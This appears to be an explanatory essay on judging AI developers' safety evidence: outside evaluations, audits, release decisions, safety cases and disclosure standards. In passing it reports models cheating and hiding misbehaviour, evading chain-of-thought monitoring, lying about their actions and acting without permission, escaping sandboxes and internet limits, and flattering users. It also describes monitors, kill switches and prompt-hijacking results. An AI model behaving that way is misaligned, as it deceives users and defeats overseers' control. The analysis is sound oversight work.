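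Confidentiality agreements give developers more direct control. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the two organizations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

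A company's right to block publication of outside tests can weaken the evidence from a favourable report when the company uses several testers. Suppose, for illustration, that each test has a 30% chance of clearing an unsafe model. With one tester, a favourable report is as informative as it would be without the right to block, because the company would have published it anyway. But if the company uses four independent testers and publishes only the favourable results, the chance that an unsafe model gets at least one favourable report rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Readers therefore need to know how many outsiders tested the model, including any whose findings weren't published.

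A statement about redactions also helps, because readers then know roughly how much depends on the text they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers can't answer some questions if they only have access to the finished model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, because if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it would probably notice worse ones too. But METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether such a model behaves better or only hides its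 misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The later models provide evidence for this concern. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to the card highlights thezvi quotes.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what such evaluators can do. METR lists it as running from August to October, so it began before the promise and can't count as a result of it.

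The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation took 11 weeks and included staff interviews and data on unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's combined benchmark index, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

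The index alone can't show why progress sped up. With access to internal data, METR could rule out one obvious explanation, that Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute faster. It could also compare the index with what employees believed. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Individual productivity is different from the pace of a whole company's progress, and the gap between the staff estimate and the index is another reason not to substitute one for the other.

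These findings are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The estimate's interval includes values above and below a doubling, so it doesn't show whether the company has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's own estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

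METR had deep access, but it acknowledges that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for whether the acceleration will continue. Readers can't examine the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's assessment of it.

METR's list of assessments includes no equivalent investigation at OpenAI since the September promise, though OpenAI could choose another evaluator. METR has proposed that embedded teams also study whether training suppresses evidence of misalignment and whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm undetected.

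### Levels of assurance

Both a two-week test and an 11-week investigation can appear in a system card as "independent evaluation". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to show this difference. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Higher levels support stronger conclusions because the auditor has to take less on trust.

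METR's own work shows how the conclusion changes with the access, although it didn't carry out these projects as audits under the proposed levels.

| METR's work | What it could see | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The model, some of its reasoning and OpenAI's unverified answers | The risk is low if the answers are true |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | The unredacted report and other material from Anthropic | Whether the argument follows from the evidence supplied |
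| Investigation of research at Anthropic | Internal measurements, results for unreleased models and staff interviews | How much progress has sped up, and roughly how much of that is due to AI |

None of this work would reach the highest level. Even at Anthropic, METR worked largely with data that the company provided, and a company determined to mislead METR could have withheld or altered some of it. There's no sign that Anthropic did so, but ruling it out would take different access, such as the ability to pull records directly from the company's systems without warning.

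### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires an audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York do not require such audits.

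Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company complies with the requirements for a safety framework. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence that the company had the required framework and put it into practice, but not that its latest model was safe.

The developer also chooses and hires the auditor. The law requires it to "retain" a third party (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Financial auditing usually works the same way, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to this problem and to alternatives.

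While the bill was in committee, one critic complained that it would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, CNHI reports. Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audits, helped shape the rules as one of those who recommended or requested changes.

TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The objection is reasonable because each company writes its own framework. A vague commitment is also much easier to satisfy than a precise one, so audits could encourage companies to promise less. But somebody has to interpret the frameworks that are already vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acted on its own interpretation. An auditor who had seen the internal records would at least give readers a second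 interpretation.

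## How should a release decision weigh evidence of different kinds?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model based on scores, red-team findings, internal verdicts and outside reports. This is easy when the evidence agrees. It conflicted when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and each company had to choose which evidence to trust.

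### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked each update. It ran fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".

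The update generally did well on the fixed tests, and the A/B users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, but launched it because users had responded well.

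The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It now describes the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

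He's right about this launch, but that doesn't mean hunches should generally outrank numbers. A good result counts against a fault only if a faulty model would have been less likely to produce it, and these results didn't meet that test. A sycophantic model can be as good at mathematics as any other, so the mathematics scores were no evidence either way. People often like flattery, so the A/B results were no evidence against sycophancy and may even have been weak evidence for it.

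The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, which pushed the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test then measured that approval, partly with the same kind of ratings. Each of the update's changes, including the new signal, had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

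How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If they feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, it raises the chance only to about 12%. OpenAI's account doesn't include the testers' track record, so their hunch may seem more reliable in hindsight than it did at the time.

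But even a 12% chance of a serious fault would justify a short delay to find out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have spent a few days on targeted tests. The comment "slightly off" justified those tests, even though it was a poor reason to scrap the update.

OpenAI changed its process afterwards. It had used its tests of deception and hallucination (making up facts) more to track progress than to block launches. It now promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would publish known limitations with each update. The promise to block launches matters most, because it means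 popularity with users can no longer outweigh a sign of bad behaviour.

Two later decisions suggest that OpenAI has kept to this at least some of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and also pushed ahead without permission.

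### The Opus 5 decision on novel weapons

Anthropic had the opposite problem with Opus 5, whose test scores were more worrying than what staff observed. Opus 5 scored level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead on the automated tests, which included eight attempts per model on the RNA task and eight on each of five versions of the virus-shell task. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model for developing new biological weapons, mainly because of the protein-design trial, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one Opus 5 run delivered 17 and the other none.

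Three runs can't show much by themselves. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would belong to Mythos 5 a third of the time. One run of one model and two of the other can't give a more decisive result than that. With three more 24-hour runs, Anthropic could have run each model three times. If Mythos 5 had then succeeded every time and Opus 5 never, the equivalent chance would have been one in 20.

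The use of an early snapshot is also a problem, because later training could plausibly stop a model from getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic does not report repeating the trial with the released version.

Expert testing might have shown whether the model was more capable than its predecessors, but Anthropic skipped it under its general rule that it may omit expensive studies of models that don't advance the frontier. That rule saves experts' time, but it only works when other evidence has already shown that a model is no more capable than earlier ones, and the scores here didn't show that.

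Anthropic's reasoning has a good defence, though. The protein-design trial is much closer than the automated tests to the long projects that the threshold concerns, so its results can be more useful even if they are less precise.

Anthropic's staff also looked at why the runs failed. Both Opus 5 runs failed in the same way, and the card reports several other cases where the model spent hours debugging its own checks until it ran out of time. When failures have a visible, recurring cause, fewer are needed to show that they aren't bad luck. Opus 5 also fell slightly behind on the longer version of the RNA task, over eight runs per model, which is further evidence that its failures weren't just bad luck.

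The strongest argument for Anthropic's decision is that it didn't require Opus 5 to be weaker than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is comfortably below the threshold, a model that only equals it is too. The trial is crucial only if Mythos 5 was close to the threshold, and the Opus 5 card doesn't show how far below it was.

The evidence supports the claim that Opus 5 isn't much more dangerous in biology than Mythos 5, which is enough for the release decision if the margin was decent. It doesn't adequately support Anthropic's stronger claim that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 in this area. Any mistake in the earlier assessment of Mythos 5 would also affect this whole argument.

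OpenAI trusted numbers over its testers' impressions, while Anthropic trusted a few closely observed runs over its numbers. But both gave more weight to the evidence that made a release easier. Two decisions can't establish a bias, and OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reviewers can still check themselves by imagining the results reversed. For example, Anthropic could ask whether it would have declared the threshold crossed after three runs if Opus 5 had delivered 30 designs and Mythos 5 none. If it would have asked for more runs first, it had the same reason to ask for them in July.

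A mistake about biological weapons would also be harder to reverse. Nobody can withdraw a weapon design once a hostile team has it, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, although it couldn't undo the advice people had already acted on. A release decision about biological weapons risk therefore needs stronger evidence than one about a chatbot's personality.

### How a safety case organises the argument

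Google DeepMind requires safety cases before some releases. Industries where failures can kill people used them first, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and AI developers are now borrowing the idea.

A safety case starts with a top claim about the system and the setting in which people will use it. The writers break this claim into sub-claims small enough to test and attach evidence to each. They also state the reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call "defeaters", and either answer each one or explain why they accept the remaining risk.

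The biology argument in Anthropic's card fits this form fairly well, though the card doesn't set it out this way. The top claim would be that Opus 5, released with its safeguards, won't give a well-funded team the scarce expertise it needs to develop a new biological weapon.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that can support it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't replace the missing specialists | Benchmark scores, long trials, tests by experts | Only three long runs, on an early snapshot for Opus 5, and no expert tests |
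| If it can, the filters keep a determined team from getting the help | Red-team attacks on the protected product | Attackers may find a method the testers didn't try |
| If the filters fail, staff notice and cut off access | Monitoring results, and drills that time the response | A skilled team may make its requests look like ordinary research |
| Customers get the same model and safeguards that the company tested | Release records that name the snapshot, the settings and the person who checked them | The company reports the best biology scores across several snapshots |

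Benchmarks are most useful for the first sub-claim. A low score can help rule out an ability if the test is suitable and the testers got the model's best performance. Red-team findings are most useful for the second sub-claim. A successful attack on the filters refutes it until someone fixes the problem, even if scores elsewhere are good.

Governance records are the natural evidence for the last sub-claim, which is about what the company did. They can't support the first, because a signature isn't evidence of what a model can do in biology. If reviewers had expert knowledge or confidential data relevant to the model's abilities, the case should include that knowledge or data as separate evidence.

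This structure also shows that doubts about the last sub-claim matter most, because all the others depend on it. If customers get a different model or weaker filters than those tested, most of the evidence in the table doesn't apply to the product they use. The first three sub-claims describe successive barriers, so the top claim can still hold if one of them fails.

A safety case for the GPT-4o update would have needed a sub-claim that the model behaves as OpenAI intends. The testers' unease would have appeared as an unresolved doubt about that sub-claim. Good results in mathematics couldn't have resolved it, and the people approving the launch would have had to write down why they were going ahead anyway.

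### Mistakes in adding up evidence

A common mistake is to count the same result twice. Suppose a reader gives a model even odds of being safe, then sees a test result that is five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to 17%. If reviewers then approve the model purely because of that test, their approval adds no evidence, and the chance should stay at 17%. A reader who treats the approval as a second result of equal strength will put it at 4%.

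Repeating a conclusion across documents can also make it look better supported than it is. Anthropic estimated alignment risk as "very low" in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview and in the system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The two cards add tests of the newer models but take most of their background reasoning from the Mythos Preview update. An error in that reasoning would affect all three documents, so together they provide much less evidence than three independent assessments would.

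People also treat tests as independent when they share a flaw. Imagine three tests that each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But suppose that half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as the model recognising that it's being tested and holding back. The chance that all three miss the ability is then

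0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%

The first term is the chance that the shared flaw is present, and the second covers cases where the tests fail separately. The shared flaw makes it about 13 times as likely that every test will miss the problem. A fourth test of the same kind would hardly help, but one that the model can't recognise as a test would help much more.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works well if the layers fail for different reasons. But if alignment tests and monitoring both depend on reading a model's chain of thought, both are weaker when the model's intentions don't appear there.

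A third mistake is to substitute many weak results for a strong one. Weak evidence accumulates, but slowly. If a result is 1.1 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, ten independent results like it favour safety by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. It would take 32 of them to match one good trial with a factor of 20. Results that are equally likely from a safe or an unsafe model add nothing, however many there are.

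Weak evidence of danger needs the same treatment. Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic considers notable. Because those tasks concern known viruses, the scores are a good reason to apply safeguards against known weapons, but they are weak evidence of whether Opus 5 can replace a specialist who designs new ones.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

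OpenAI has started with safety cases for training, because its models can now do damage before release. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff weren't sure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

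A safety case can expose this kind of gap before an incident does. The claim "We monitor training" contains at least three sub-claims: that the monitor will notice the problem, that someone or something will decide to stop the run, and that the run will stop. In September, only the first of these held up.

Nine days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends that developers:

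- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environments;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning;
- have advanced models attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments that are meant to contain them;
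- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically after a serious alert.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company should decide on a release.

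For decisions about training, thezvi's list includes dissents, a statement of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. For the dissents, OpenAI proposes pre-mortems, in which people assume a project has already gone wrong and explain how it happened. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to object isn't limited to one level of management. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

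By November, some of this was in place. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each job also gets an ID, and the software running the model checks that ID with Control Room before producing more output. Once someone orders a job to stop, it can get no further output after 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, all requests fail.

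Control Room fixes the last of the three steps in monitoring, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about when to stop a run, which was part of the problem in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't released independent test results or figures for how often false alarms have led the system to stop a job.

For the detection step, OpenAI replayed the record of July's Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This is useful evidence for the sub-claim that the monitor notices problems, but it's a single incident that OpenAI had already studied when it improved the monitoring. September's quick alert is better evidence because nobody had planned that incident.

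In its post of 18 November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As a model gains wider access during deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. The evidence therefore has to change between stages. Proof that a sandbox is secure is useful during training but has little bearing on a released agent that works on people's own computers.

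At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer with inconclusive evidence would have to wait, whereas OpenAI went ahead with its April 2025 launch despite inconclusive evidence.

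### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the British government, condemned that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards unresolved and failed to deal with the risk of a fuel fire.

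AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A team that has trained ten models without a disaster may assume that the eleventh is safe and look for evidence to fill in the form. If OpenAI's rule for research jobs requires researchers to supply a safety case for each new experiment, many will want to copy the last one. Software can check that a job has an approved case attached, but not that anyone thought hard about it.

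The reply is that the Nimrod's safety case failed because people did it badly. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove the aircraft was safe.

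OpenAI's pre-mortems serve much the same purpose, since they assign someone to explain how a training run could go wrong. They will help only if the people who approve the run have to answer the objections. thezvi also worries about OpenAI's habit of listing risks one by one, because a team can address every risk on its list and still miss a failure that nobody wrote down.

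## How can a reader check a disclosure's claims against its evidence?

Most readers never see a company's safety case, raw results or reviewers' notes. They can still use the published disclosure to check whether the company gives evidence for each claim and whether that evidence is strong enough to support it. When the evidence is public, the second check may take no expertise in AI, as a case about a much simpler product shows.

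### An accurate score for the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that predicts whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated.

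According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado never tested the model on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers submitted. Workado took the 98.3% figure from results for academic text that the students had posted online.

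The students had also posted weaker results. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Accuracy counts correct classifications of both kinds of text. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of each, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have rarely mistaken human writing for AI writing, but missed nearly half of the AI-written texts.

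When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, a broader claim than the complaint's figure supports.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims.

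Customers may never see those records. The FTC's final order does not require Workado to post a statement of its evidence within a day of making a claim, although *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's summary of the proposed order, describes such a duty. The FTC also rejected requests from two advocacy groups for independent testing.

The 98.3% figure was a reasonable claim about academic abstracts, but Workado applied it to everything else without supporting evidence. The order binds only Workado, though developers of much larger models can make the same mistake.

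### How much do developers disclose?

Anyone could have checked Workado's claim, because the students had published their bad results along with their good ones. AI developers often publish less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. Seven companies prepared their own reports and the index team prepared six more. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, because it disclosed nearly everything the index covers. The score isn't evidence that IBM's models are safer than its rivals' or that its statements are accurate.

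Safety topics have some of the largest gaps in public documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to search for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then labelled each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label was used. The process cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Across all 50 models, 148 of 200 possible points were lost for deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

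These totals depend heavily on the weights. Naming the organisation that developed a model earns one point, the same as reporting red-team results, though jailbreaks and adversarial robustness earn points separately. The paper itself also needs checking, since its text describes 23 subsections but its table lists 36.

A disclosure can mention a danger without giving evidence about it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't explain how anyone had tested it. More popular models weren't better documented. The study mostly counted keywords,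 so a card could get credit for a warning without describing a test.

Evaluation reports give especially little detail about the conditions of the testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 by hand, giving each item 0 if absent, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 1.15 for how they evaluated it, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid them. Only three reports included any information on integrity, and it mostly concerned the people who provided human comparison scores, not the testers.

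Reports of benchmark scores also tend to omit test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the study's software didn't capture, so the true share missing could be smaller.

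Readers can seldom compare a score with another party's result, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

All five studies mainly measure whether developers report something, not whether it's true. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that stated nobody had reviewed it and justified that choice. A company could score well on all of these measures by making false statements. Completeness is still useful, because readers can't check a condition that a developer never mentions.

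### Three reporting standards

Researchers have proposed standards for what developers should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks about chemical and biological dangers, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which give the context of an evaluation and can form part of a system card. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, which use software to combine existing information about models, benchmarks and test runs.

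| Standard | What it covers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Is the test relevant to the threat? How did the developer build and score it, and get the model's best performance? How precise is the result, how do people do on the same test, and what result would have changed the conclusion? |
| Audit cards | Any evaluation of a model | Who tested it? What did they test, and how? What access and resources did they have? Who chose and paid them? Who reviewed the work? |
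| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Could someone rerun the test? How complete is the documentation? Who reported the score? Can readers compare it with other scores? |

The standards would help readers find different problems, though none of them measures the quality of the test itself. An audit card for METR's hurried test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should state how long the testers had and which snapshots they received. An Evaluation Card should include a warning that GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses. STREAM has the strictest requirements for drawing a conclusion about danger from a score.

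*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It merged some of the criteria's alternatives, which left 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For any single test, the reports met considerably fewer criteria. Google's at least partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

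All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a clear account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Practice has since improved in places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, gives pass marks for biology tests, so readers can at least see which scores would have raised concern.

The o3 report shows why the format of a test matters. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test made by SecureBio, and both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling.

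Comparisons with human scores can mislead in the same way. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores for six tests, Gemini scored higher on three and roughly the same on the rest. But they acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts'.

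STREAM's first version leaves out red teaming and trials with people. It includes two good questions about governance reviews: how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they had any notable disagreements. Audit cards can cover red teaming, but a reader would also need the number of attempts, the attacker's methods and the severity of each failure.

### Results that the disclosure omits

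A disclosure can mislead readers by omitting results, even if every result it reports is accurate. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared a new model with a competitor's outdated scores. They also warn against reporting only tests run with the safeguards on.

Choosing among benchmarks can mislead even without choosing among runs. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the company compares them on 40 independent benchmarks. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of putting the new model ahead by more than the usual 95% margin of error. The chance of at least one such lead is

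1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%

If the company advertises only that benchmark, readers will see a correct score, a correct error bar and an improvement that doesn't exist.

Outsiders can't see unreported runs, but they can look for signs of them by comparing the list of tests in a new system card with the list in the previous one. A test may be missing for an innocent reason, as when OpenAI retired its flawed protein-binding test and said why. It is more suspicious when a test disappears without explanation just as a model is expected to do badly on it.

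Readers should also check whether a result from another snapshot makes the released model look more or less dangerous. Reporting the highest biology score from several snapshots, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, may overstate the danger, which is a fairly safe mistake. Treating an early snapshot's failures in the protein-design trial as a sign of weakness may understate the danger, so it was much more important to repeat that trial on the final model than to repeat the tests that produced the high scores.

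### When a developer withholds details

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Details of a biological test could help someone misuse a model. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test for later models. A company's methods for getting the best performance from its model may be commercially valuable.

Each reason for withholding information justifies leaving out only certain details, so readers can check whether the reason fits what is missing. Naming a pathogen could be dangerous, but stating the number of questions in a test or the margin of error would not help anyone make a weapon. Keeping most questions secret is reasonable because publishing them could spoil the test, but Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can usually publish one example with the sensitive parts removed. They also note that some missing details, such as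 the number of questions, are already public in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

For genuinely sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party. Under STREAM, the details then count as reported. This is a sensible compromise, but the third party needs to specify what it saw. "An outside expert reviewed our methods" could mean that the expert read a summary or examined every prompt and transcript.

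### Rewriting three claims from system cards

The same method works for all three kinds of evidence. A reader finds the conditions behind a claim, which may be many pages away from it, and identifies what is missing. The reader then rewrites the claim so that it is no stronger than the evidence supports.

The benchmark example is Claude Opus 5's score of 59% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 experts. A reader might conclude that the model is nearly three times as good at virology as a virologist. The 59% comes from the harder version of the test, so it represents much more ability than o3's 59% in 2025. Anthropic's policy of reporting the best result from several snapshots also applies. The headline comparison doesn't identify the snapshot, give a margin of error or connect the score to what someone could do in a laboratory. A more careful version would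 be:

The best-scoring snapshot of Claude Opus 5 got 59% of SecureBio's virology questions entirely right, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 experts. The score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

The red-team example also comes from the Opus 5 card. When an automated attacker tried to hijack the model while it was operating a computer, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. That sounds like about one chance in 200 for an attacker. But all of the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5%. If attempts there were independent, an attacker who made ten of them would have a 54% chance of at least one success, compared with about 5% if the overall rate applied. The more useful claim is:

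With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5 resisted an automated attacker in 13 of 14 scenarios. In the other, about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded.

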